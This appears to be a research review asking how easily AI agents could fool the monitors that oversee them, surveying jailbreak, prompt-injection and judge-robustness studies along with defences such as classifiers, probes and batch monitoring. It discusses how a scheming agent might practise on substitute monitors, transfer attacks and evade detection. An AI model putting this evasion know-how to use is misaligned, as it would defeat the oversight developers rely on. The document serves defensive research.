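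On balance, there is good evidence that general ability makes a model a better attacker, but weaker evidence that it protects a target. Deliberate work on safeguards seems to protect a target more than general ability does.

### Monitors that are weaker than the agent

A developer has to pay for a monitor on top of the agent, and a monitor that reads every action processes a lot of text, so there is a strong reason to choose a smaller, cheaper model. The agent would then be more capable than the monitor, and Panfilov and co-authors found that attacks succeed most when the attacker is more capable than the target. This capability gap would widen whenever the developer upgraded the agent and kept the old monitor. In the invented example, an agent that scores 70% would get past an equally capable monitor half the time and past one that scores 50% about 84% of the time.

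According to the UK AI Security Institute, a weak monitor could miss a harmful conversation if an attacker and a capable model communicate in a language or code that the monitor doesn't understand. A more capable model may then be easier to attack than a less capable one, which couldn't follow the code either. Having the monitor flag anything it can't read would partly fix this. It wouldn't help against an action whose wording is plain but whose purpose takes expert knowledge to see, such as a subtle change to a financial model.

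The curves for chatbots may not apply to monitors at all. MMLU-Pro may not measure a monitor's relevant ability well, because a classifier trained for one task can do that task well without being able to pass a general exam. The purpose-built classifier in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recognised far more harmful replies than the general chat models did, and a comparison of exam scores would not have predicted this. Because the effort developers put into safeguards matters so much for chatbots, a small monitor with thorough adversarial training could also be harder to fool than a large one that was only instructed to look for problems.

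The 22 attackers in these experiments also had advantages that an agent may lack. They no longer refused requests, were told to attack, and could fail up to 24 times without penalty. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an 84% success rate over 25 attempts would mean about a 7% chance on each. An agent that got one attempt at a weaker monitor would then usually fail, even at a capability gap where the curve shows a high success rate.

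A direct test would need to vary agent and monitor ability separately while keeping the monitors' training and instructions the same. The chatbot results give reason to expect that a stronger agent would do better. They are much weaker evidence about how large a monitor has to be, or how much training could make up for a monitor being small.

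## How much is lost when the target reveals little or nothing?

In most of the experiments described so far, the attacker read the target's full reply after every attempt. An agent watched by a monitor would usually learn much less, perhaps only that the monitor had blocked an action, or perhaps nothing. Researchers have studied the first case by giving the attacker a single yes-or-no signal per query, and the second by having it prepare an attack on one model and then trying that attack, unchanged, on another.

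### One bit per query

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on two of the best-defended systems in public use. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). One target was Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which read conversations with Claude and block those in which the user seeks help with, for example, misusing biology. The other was the classifier that screens inputs to OpenAI's GPT-5. After each query, the attacker learned only whether the classifier had flagged it.

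The attacker searched for a prefix, text placed before a harmful question to stop the classifier from flagging it. It found one for each system, and both prefixes worked on questions not used in the search.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score in 50 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
| Anthropic's classifiers, with simple follow-up prompting | same prefix | same prefix | 68% | 80.4% |
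| OpenAI's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The scores come from a rubric that checks each answer for specific technical details, so they are not success rates. Without the attack, both systems scored 0%. The averages leave out every attempt that the classifier blocked or the main model refused, so a typical single attempt would do worse than they suggest.

The result is still notable because people had spent about 3,700 hours attacking an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers, for prizes of up to $15,000, and had found one universal jailbreak. The automated search cost about a twentieth of a cent per query.

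Revealing only the verdict did not make the classifiers safe, but the attack needed a very large number of queries. The same method took 25,000 to 30,000 queries to beat a much simpler classifier, GPT-4.1-nano with instructions to answer "block" or "allow". PAIR sends at most 90 queries per goal. It uses the target's full replies, but its original targets also had far weaker defences, so limited feedback explains only part of the difference.

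### What the attack needed besides queries

A program ran the search by changing the prefix at random, one fragment at a time, and keeping the changes that helped. No language model reasoned about the classifier. The prefix in the team's published example is a jumble of word fragments from several languages. This is evidence of what a well-designed program can do with hundreds of thousands of flags, not that a model could work out a way past a monitor from ten.

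Designing the attack program in UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* took ingenuity and months of work. In the team's comparison, trying random prefixes never got past even the GPT-4.1-nano classifier. The paper reports that a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with the team's help. *AUTORISE* and *RedDarwin* showed that agents can now rewrite attack programs by themselves, so designing such a program may become less of an obstacle. But those agents had rich feedback on every version they tried.

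The attack also had help with the main model. Claude or GPT-5 could still refuse a request that got past the classifier, so Davies and colleagues used a simple jailbreak, found by people, to deal with refusals. This help matters less for monitoring, because a scheming agent would already be willing to take the forbidden action and would need only to get past the monitor.

A more serious qualification is that the team's accounts were exempt from bans. OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary account for the repeated flags long before the search finished.

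The method also assumes that the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same input, and the team did not test it on highly random classifiers. Anthropic reproduced the attack and found, in preliminary work, that choosing at random between two similar classifiers for each query may help defend against it, even if the attack can beat either one alone. Training a classifier on successful prefixes may help it recognise new ones. Classifiers that use a model's internal activity instead of its text may also be harder to beat.

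### Monitoring across many interactions

Davies and colleagues doubt that better classifiers alone would solve the problem, because their method exploits general properties of trained classifiers rather than a single flaw a developer could fix. They recommend that defenders also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions, which they call batch-level monitoring. Each query in the search may look like any other blocked request, but hundreds of thousands of related requests that trigger many flags are easy to notice. They compare this to ordinary cybersecurity, where defenders combine several sources of evidence, review activity live and afterwards, and accept that some attacks will get through.

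The argument applies even more strongly to a developer that monitors its own agents. An attacker can spread queries to a public service over many accounts, and the service has to work out which accounts belong to the same attacker. A developer already has the logs of all its agents and can count the flags against each agent, or against all copies of the same model. An agent that needed close to 660,000 queries would almost certainly be noticed.

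However, batch-level monitoring has to catch the attacker while it is still searching for a prefix. The search produces many flags, but the finished prefix needs only one interaction to work. If the attacker runs the search on a private copy of the classifier, or on a different model that behaves similarly, the real system's logs will contain nothing unusual until the attack arrives.

### How well PAIR's and TAP's prompts transfer

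PAIR and TAP both tested whether prompts that jailbroke one model would work on others. PAIR found prompts that jailbroke GPT-4 for 48 of 100 goals. Unchanged, 71% of these prompts also worked on Vicuna, 65% on GPT-3.5, 44% on Gemini Pro, 2% on Llama-2 and none on Claude 2. Prompts found on Vicuna transferred less well, with 52% working on GPT-3.5, 27% on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro.

The zero for Claude 2 shows little about transfer, because PAIR also failed on every goal when it attacked Claude 2 directly. The other percentages are flattering in one respect, since they cover only goals for which PAIR had already found a working prompt. Counting all the goals gives a better idea of what an attacker loses by practising on Vicuna and then sending one prompt to the real target:

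| Target | PAIR, direct attack | PAIR, practice on Vicuna | TAP, direct attack | TAP, practice on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 46% | 76% | 22% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 24% | 90% | 14% |
| Gemini Pro | 73% | 22% | 96% | 54% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | not tested | 60% | 8% |

The direct attacks could make many queries per goal and get feedback after each one, while the practised attack had only one query per goal. The two studies also used different goals, judges and versions of the GPT models, so figures can be compared only within each method.

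The loss varies widely by method and target. PAIR kept nine-tenths of its success on GPT-3.5 but under a third on Gemini Pro, while TAP kept more than half on Gemini Pro and less than a sixth on GPT-4. Very little carried over to the targets with the most safety training. A developer therefore can't estimate a blind attacker's success rate by reducing a published rate by a fixed fraction.

Attack prompts seem to transfer better when they are developed on a better-defended model than Vicuna. Of the 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4-Turbo, 34 also worked on GPT-4o, compared with 20 of the 49 that had worked on Vicuna. But GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o come from the same company, which may explain much of the difference. On Claude 3 Opus, 6 of the 42 GPT-4-Turbo prompts and 4 of the 49 Vicuna prompts worked, which is too close to show a difference.

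TAP's advantage over PAIR on GPT-4-Turbo did not transfer to Claude 3 Opus either. In the same study, PAIR jailbroke GPT-4-Turbo for 22 goals, and 7 of those prompts also worked on Claude 3 Opus. TAP found nearly twice as many jailbreaks, but no more than 7 transferred. A longer search with feedback may mostly add attacks that are specific to the model used in the search.

PAIR's developers think their prompts transfer because they are written in ordinary language and exploit weaknesses that models share after training on similar text. The strings of word fragments that GCG produces on Vicuna usually transferred worse, which supports that explanation. GPT-3.5 was an exception in PAIR's study, where 57% of GCG's strings worked on it, compared with 52% of PAIR's prompts. In TAP's study, only 4 of 50 GCG strings worked on GPT-3.5.

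### Why attacks transfer between models

If shared weaknesses explain transfer, it should be strongest between models that process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They applied 33 known jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 attacks, and collected ten replies to each attack from every model. A judge scored each reply from 0 to 1. An attack's strength on the source model, where the attacker practises, is its average score there:

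$$\mu(\tilde p) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \text{JUDGE}(p, r_j)$$

p is the original request, p̃ is the request after the jailbreak technique has altered it, and r_j is the j-th reply. An attack on the target counts as successful if its best score in ten replies is at least 0.5.

To compare two models, the researchers used 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the measure would not depend on how either model refuses. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that a model represents most similarly in its internal activity. A model might place a question about bread next to one about pizza dough, for example. The similarity of two models is the overlap between their sets of neighbouring pairs, G and G′:

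$$\text{similarity} = \frac{|G \cap G'|}{|G \cup G'|}$$

The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. No pair of very similar models had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

This finding could help an attacker predict which strong attacks will transfer, which was hard with those from *RedDarwin*. Angell and colleagues measured the chance that an attack that works on the target scored higher on the source, the model used for practice, than an attack that fails on the target. When that chance is high, an attacker with only one attempt can choose well by picking the attack that worked most reliably on the source. The attacker still has to know that the source resembles the target, and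 an agent that has never seen its monitor may not know this.

An attacker can also make a practice model more similar to the target. The researchers trained each of three open models to imitate another model's replies to 52,000 instructions. The instructions were all harmless, so the imitated model's owner would have seen no suspicious requests. To preserve each imitator's safety training, the researchers also trained it on its own refusals. Similarity rose, in one case from 0.28 to 0.42, and attacks that were strong on the imitator then worked better on the imitated model. This held for the 10,329 known attacks and for new ones the researchers made using gradients on the imitator.

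This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation is, because the researchers changed the similarity themselves. But training can also change which attacks count as strong on the imitator, so some of the improvement may come from selecting different attacks.

The experiment would be hard to repeat on a monitor. Each of the 52,000 replies was a full passage of text, which contains far more to imitate than a flag does. If a monitor passes nearly every harmless action, its verdicts on those actions reveal almost nothing about how it processes them. Imitation is still plausible, since researchers built a useful imitation of Proofpoint's email filter. But an agent might do better by guessing which model family its monitor comes from and practising on another model in that family.

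Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for the mechanism inside the models. They used GCG to make 10,000 strings for each of four small open models and tested how well each string worked on requests for which GCG had not optimised it. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses. To find this direction, researchers average the activity over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones:

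$$v = \overline{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \overline{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

The more a prompt's activity points along v, the more the model treats the prompt as harmful. The "push" of a string is how far it moves the activity back:

$$\text{push} = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v\rangle - \langle a_{\text{request + string}}, v\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote a dot product, which measures how far the activity points along v. Strings with a larger push transferred more often in all four models. Increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 in the most resistant model and by 20 to 40 in the others, with the other measures held at their averages. The similarity in meaning between two requests mattered little.

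When the researchers changed GCG to favour strings with a large push, success across requests on Llama 3.2 rose from 1.4% to 2.1%. So push helps to cause transfer, but favouring it did not make the attack powerful.

Most of this evidence concerns transfer between requests on the same model. The researchers tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. Strings from Llama 3.2, the better-defended of the two, worked on Qwen more often than Qwen's strings worked on Llama. Push again predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but so few strings transferred from Qwen to Llama that the analysis found no significant effect.

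A monitor does not refuse requests, so this account may not apply exactly. But a monitor probably has an internal representation of harmfulness, and an attack that weakens that representation in one model could weaken it in a related one. An agent without access to the monitor's weights could only measure this effect in a substitute model and assume that the monitor is similar.

### Attacks from strong and weak models

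The asymmetry between Llama 3.2 and Qwen also appears in attacks that people wrote against much more capable models. Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks from their prompt-injection competition and ran them on 15 models: the 13 from the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and a second version of Kimi K2. The results depended heavily on which model each attack had originally worked on.

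| Model the attacks had beaten | Success on other models |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% on Claude Opus 4.5, over 10% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

For comparison, many attacks failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had beaten. Repeats were fairly reliable on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the success rate was only somewhere above 50%. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 therefore worked on unfamiliar models about as often as attacks generally worked a second time on the same model.

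Dziemian and colleagues suggest that beating a well-defended model requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while simpler tricks are enough against a vulnerable one. One participant in the competition submitted a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that presented the situation as a simulation with its own control panel. These attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on 9 models.

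The competition probably overstates how well attacks transfer, for three reasons. Participants could reuse attacks that had worked on another model, so some that beat Opus 4.5 may already have beaten weaker models. Only 44 attacks in the selection came from Opus 4.5. Attacks also beat it in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main competition, and those 13 may have been the easiest to attack on any model.

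The attackers also knew much more than an agent would about its monitor. They saw the whole conversation before the injected text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. With similar information and no queries, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human contestants in OpenAI's tests, so knowing the situation can help a lot even without feedback.

These results suggest that an agent would do better to practise on a substitute at least as robust as the monitor. But such a substitute is hard to beat. Even with full feedback, people in the competition seldom beat Opus 4.5. An easy substitute would give the agent many more successes, but those attacks would be of little use against a robust monitor. Attacks also transferred unevenly for the attackers that Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues trained and for an early version of GPT-Red.

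Attacks that beat a company's strongest model may work on many weaker ones, so a developer that runs a cheap monitor should test it with attacks found on the best-defended models available.

### One attempt after a period of practice

All of these tests reused finished attacks. An agent could instead apply what it has learned about why attacks work to write a new one for each situation. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this, called AHA, in *Agent Hacks Agents*. They tested it against the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, each running three different models from Chinese companies, on three sets of tasks. The attackers ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

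AHA starts with a discovery stage. Before each attack, it writes down why it expects the attack to work and what observation would disprove that explanation. It then runs the attack and compares the record of the target's behaviour with the prediction. An explanation that holds up repeatedly becomes what the researchers call a vulnerability concept. One such concept is that an agent may accept a claim of ownership in place of proof. It applies when nothing else checks authorisation before a sensitive action, and it would be refuted if the agent verified the claim. Eight tests supported this concept and none refuted it.

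After discovery, the researchers froze the concepts and gave AHA one attempt at each new case from the same test sets. It succeeded in 47.0% of cases on average, while the best of five rival methods, an adaptation of *AUTORISE*, reached 32.8%. AHA's success rate ranged from about 76% on AgentHazard, where the attacker is the user and can send several messages, to about 23% on AgentDyn, where the attack is placed in material that the agent reads.

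AHA's lead over the rival methods needs some qualification. Replaying the attacks published with the test sets, without discovering new ones, succeeded about 37% of the time on average, more often than any of the rivals. AHA also used a stronger model for its research than most of the rivals did. When Mao and colleagues gave AHA the same model as four of the rivals and attacked one target, it tied with the best of them on AgentHazard and led by one point on DTap, the third test set, but it still led by about 11 points on AgentDyn.

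AHA had only one attempt at each new case, but during discovery it had already made between 28 and 100 attacks on the same agent, running the same model, on tasks of the same kind. After each attack, it could examine the messages, the actions and the verdict. It also had information about which agent it was attacking and which tools that agent had. To be in the same position, a scheming agent would need a long period of open practice against its actual monitor, which a sensible developer would not allow.

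Tests of the concepts on new targets come closer to a blind attack. On AgentHazard, concepts found on one model kept an average of 88% of the success that the target's own concepts had, but the results varied widely. Concepts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked better on MiniMax-M2.7 than that model's own did (87% against 76%), while concepts from MiniMax-M2.7 reached only 43% on Kimi-K2.6, compared with 71% for Kimi's own. Moving concepts between Claude Code and Codex lowered success by 6 to 9 percentage points.

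Success rates could fall much more when the concepts were moved to a different kind of task. Concepts from DTap succeeded in 54% of AgentHazard cases but in only 8% of AgentDyn cases. The researchers found that concepts that depend on one working environment carry over poorly to another. Practice on a similar monitor might therefore be of little use to an agent if the real monitor guarded a different kind of work.

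Success during discovery was also a poor guide to success on new cases. AHA includes a critic, a separate model that periodically reviews the concepts for lucky results and gaps. In one set-up, removing the critic lowered the success rate during discovery only slightly, from 74.0% to 72.5%, but lowered it on new cases by almost 18 percentage points.

### Repairing the weakness behind an attack

The explanations that help an attacker reuse an attack can also show a defender what to fix. Mao and colleagues grouped their concepts into eight families and wrote a patch for each of the seven that occurred on AgentHazard. One patch checks authorisation before a sensitive action. Another checks the combined effect of several steps before the agent carries them out, because edits that look harmless individually can together remove a security control.

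With all the patches in place, the success rate on AgentHazard fell from about 76% to 35%. The strongest general defence in the comparison, Llama Guard 3, left the success rate about 14 points higher than the patches did. Llama Guard 3 is a newer version of the filter that protected the targets in TAP's tests. Checking the condition an attack depends on therefore worked better than screening messages for anything that looked harmful.

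About a third of the attacks still succeeded after the patches. The patches were least effective against attacks that presented the task as fiction or imitated a trusted signal, perhaps because those attacks don't depend on a single missing check. AHA found the tested attacks before the patches, so it would probably recover some of its lost success if it could search for new attacks on the patched agent.

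## Is a monitor harder to fool than a chatbot?

A monitor that is a general chat model instructed to look for harm seems about as easy to fool as a chatbot is to jailbreak, and in some tests easier. A classifier trained to spot one kind of harm can be much harder to fool, though attackers have beaten the best of these too.

### How the two tasks differ

An attacker needs only one wrong verdict to get past a monitor, whereas jailbreaking a chatbot means getting a long answer that is both forbidden and useful. For example, an agent trying to copy a private folder only needs the monitor to approve a single action.

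Other differences help the monitor. Many jailbreaks work by giving a chatbot a reason to help the person who writes to it, which is a chatbot's job but not a monitor's. A monitor also normally returns only a verdict, so an attacker can't build rapport with it over ten turns, as Hagendorff and colleagues' attackers did.

| Difference | Whom it helps |
|---|---|
| One wrong verdict is enough | The attacker |
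| The agent writes much of what the monitor reads | The attacker |
| The monitor does not converse | The monitor |
| The monitor may see the whole record of actions | Mostly the monitor, since failed attempts count as evidence, but a long record also has more room for misleading text |
| Several monitors can check the same action | The monitor, if they make different mistakes |
| The monitor can pass doubtful cases to people | The monitor, if there are few enough cases to read |
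| The monitor must rarely flag harmless actions | The attacker |

The last row limits what a developer can gain from the others. A monitor's error rate under attack means little without its false-alarm rate, because almost any monitor becomes hard to fool if it flags everything slightly unusual. But if a company's agents take a million harmless actions a day, a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them gives people 10,000 cases to read each day.

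### Adaptive attacks on published filters

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues adapted attacks to each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

Four of the 12 defences were filters, the defences most like monitors. A filter reads the material that an agent is about to process and blocks it if it looks like an injection. A language model attacked the filters by repeatedly rewriting its injections, with up to 800 queries per scenario. After each query, the model received feedback on how the agent had behaved, whether the filter had flagged the text, and the filter's confidence.

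The table gives results for two of the models the agents ran on. The last column gives the share of ordinary office tasks that the Gemini 2.5 Pro agent completed.

| Filter | Attack success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Attack success, GPT-5 Mini | Median queries per success, Gemini | Tasks completed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI Detector | 90% | 81% | 30 | 39% |
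| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 46 | 39% |

The filters mostly slowed the attacks down. PIGuard resisted them best, but it also blocked harmless material, so the agent completed only about half as many tasks. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

These attacks had to get past the filter and then make the agent obey. A scheming agent would need only the first step, so its task would be easier in that respect. But it would rarely see a monitor's confidence score, and a developer could use a much stronger monitor than three of the four filters, which were small classifiers built on BERT, an older kind of language model.

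Keeping a defence's design secret also gave limited protection. One of the other defences, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless substitute task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions again. With Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model, the automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked and 95% with full information. Without that information, the attack could still use feedback from its queries.

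Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People beat every defence they faced. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search tried, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues concluded that automated attacks could not yet replace human experts.

That comparison is between a crowd and a single run of a program. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios alone. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. Later, however, the attacker in *GPT-Red* succeeded in far more scenarios from another competition than the human contestants did.

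### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a better test of how robust a purpose-built monitor can be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company built them. The developer first writes a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about which content is allowed, such as a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model without safety training then uses these rules to write many harmful and harmless examples. A program varies the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

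The developer trains two classifiers on the results. One reads what the user sends, and the other reads the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it. The second classifier estimates at every token whether the full answer will be harmful and can stop the answer partway.

In the first test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. None found a universal jailbreak, defined as one that gets answers to all ten questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype they attacked refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, too much for use in a product. The most successful participants mainly exploited the automatic grader, for instance with very long answers that happened to match its criteria.

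An improved version of the classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Tests of this version also allow a fairly direct comparison between a chatbot's own resistance and a monitor's. On a large set of synthetic jailbreaks, Claude alone blocked 14%, and Claude with the classifiers blocked over 95%. The researchers had designed some of the attacks to get past classifiers, but all of them were fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would probably have done better.

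Sharma and colleagues made a similar comparison with a sample of the prompts that participants had written to beat the prototype. These prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

In a public demonstration in February 2025, four participants beat the system, one of them with a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, and nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Anthropic notes that its grader gave participants faster feedback than a real attacker would get. It also did not update the classifiers or investigate suspicious users during the week, though it could do both in normal operation.

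Sharma and colleagues also trained classifiers of five sizes on the same amount of data, and the larger ones were consistently more robust. Classifiers trained on more data were also more robust. A developer who chooses a small monitor to save money therefore gives up some protection, though more training data may recover part of it.

### The January 2026 version

The first system's output classifier read the answer without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that attackers could exploit this with answers whose meaning was clear only from the user's message. The researchers replaced the system's two classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the whole conversation that led to it.

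They then made the system cheaper. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the chatbot's internal activity, checks every exchange at almost no cost. If its score is high enough, the program calls a separate classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, and combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Here z is each model's harm score before conversion to a probability. The program blocks the exchange if the combined score is too high.

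People attacked four successive designs. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
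| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design without finding a universal jailbreak. It used far less compute than the first design and refused only one ordinary request in 2,000. So a defense can be robust without raising many false alarms, at least for a narrow subject such as chemical and biological weapons. An agent's monitor might have to watch for a much wider range of harms.

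The vulnerability rate halved when the classifier could see the whole exchange, which is some evidence that a fuller record helps a monitor. But with only two vulnerabilities in the second row, chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers also changed the questions and prizes between some of the tests.

Cunningham and colleagues add that experts outside the prize programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and substantial effort. Such tools can greatly increase the number of attempts. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated search, needed 660,000 queries to beat Anthropic's classifiers, more than three times as many attempts as people made on the final design.

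### What evasion costs the attacker

A disguise that fools a monitor is of little use if it also ruins the model's work. Nikolić and colleagues found that the PAIR and TAP jailbreaks greatly reduced accuracy, and Cunningham and colleagues found similar losses. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on the GPQA science exam, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that hid both the request and the answer.

Stronger models lose much less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models on five scientific benchmarks. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red teamers, and 19 used ciphers. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning at the maximum setting, lost 7.7%. Weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the cipher.

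Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier on 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts, depending on which chatbot the classifier protected, and reduced the chatbot's accuracy by less than 5%. The attack adds a prefix but leaves the question unchanged, so the chatbot can ignore the prefix and answer normally. Prefixes that fooled the classifier more thoroughly did not reduce accuracy more. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

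Long tasks may be an exception. The losses were greater on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test on an agentic task, some of the jailbreaks caused an average loss of 40% even for a version of Opus 4.6. An agent that had to work in cipher throughout might therefore do poor work. But if it could work normally and add misleading text only for the monitor, it might lose almost nothing.

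### How model judges cope with manipulative text

Few developers can put as much work into a monitor as Anthropic put into its classifiers. It is easier to write instructions for an existing model or download a general safety classifier. Researchers have tested both as judges of other models' answers and found much higher error rates than for Anthropic's classifiers.

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, innocent framing flipped most of the chat models' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the correct verdicts from a purpose-built HarmBench classifier. An attack that used gradients flipped 21 of 30 verdicts from the same classifier, so keeping its weights secret would have given it real protection.

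However, training a model for the job doesn't guarantee this robustness. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four safety classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. They rewrote the replies as stories, without changing whether they were harmful, and separately added three kinds of misleading text. The last column gives the worst result among the three kinds of misleading text.

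| Classifier | Harmful replies missed, unaltered | Missed when written as a story | Missed with misleading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 100% |

WildGuard was the most accurate classifier on unaltered replies and the worst under attack, so a monitor's ordinary accuracy does not reliably predict its robustness. The researchers wrote the additions in advance and used the same ones throughout, so the attacks required no feedback. HarmBench's classifier, which had resisted framing well in the other study, missed 94% of harmful replies when Eiras and colleagues made the added text much longer.

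Searching for attacks also works on judges. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a test of 15 attack methods on 12 judge models, in which PAIR fooled Qwen2.5-7B in 100% of cases and Llama-3.1-8B in 90%. PAIR did less well when Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues used it to jailbreak similar models acting as chatbots. The comparison is loose, because the studies used different tasks and the judges were not only judging safety, but it suggests that small models are at least as easy to fool when they act as judges as when they act as chatbots. Changing only the wording of a judge's instructions changed its robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a developer can improve a weak monitor with little effort by testing several versions of its instructions.

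Newer and larger models do better but still make mistakes. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), fake citations changed about 30% of the verdicts of every text-generating judge tested, including Claude Opus with reasoning switched on. They also changed 17% to 28% of the verdicts of decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers and write no text. These figures measure instability more than evasion, because a changed verdict doesn't always let a harmful item through.

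Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, gave identical attacks to eight systems, including GPT-6 Astra and a commercial decision model called Jev. When the systems had to recognise harmful requests, simple attempts to override them got at most 6% of blocked messages through. One added sentence got 56% of the messages GPT-6 Astra had blocked through, and 9% of those Jev had blocked. But the sentence changed what the message was asking for, so letting the message through was not always a mistake.

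Jev was much weaker at recognising phishing emails. It caught only 62% of them without any attack, and attacks that had never worked on harmful requests got 19% to 29% of the ones it had caught past it. Llama Guard 3 did worse, missing 62% of the phishing emails under attack that it had previously flagged. Li and colleagues suggest that judges are more robust when they can check a clear rule than when they must weigh several clues together. An agent's sabotage could break a clear rule, such as by deleting a backup, or it could take judgement to spot, such as a subtle error in a financial model. Jev was robust on harmful requests, but it also flagged 27% of harmless ones, compared with 9% to 17% for the chat models.

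Adversarial text from the watched side has weakened monitors of AI agents as well.

### Several monitors, and people to check them

An attacker who faces several monitors may have to fool most or all of them. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 39.4% of the time against a committee of three judges, 26.8% against five and 19.3% against seven. Committees worked best when their members were different kinds of models. Attacks on one open model worked on another 50.5% to 62.6% of the time, so a second open model used as a judge would catch at most about half of the attacks that got past the first.

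Other studies found less benefit from using several monitors. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several filters combined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, four safety judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on replies that all the other judges had misjudged. Such judges seem to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that a reply is safe.

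Cunningham and colleagues' results help explain the difference. Their probe and text classifier made less similar mistakes than two text classifiers did, and combining them was more robust than combining two classifiers. A probe reads the watched model's internal activity instead of its words, so text that misleads the classifier won't necessarily mislead the probe. A developer can use a probe only on models whose internals it can read, which normally include its own agents.

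Passing doubtful cases to another model or a person also helps. In Anthropic's final design, the probe sends about 55,000 of every million exchanges to the stronger classifier, and the system blocks about 500, few enough that a developer could have people review them.

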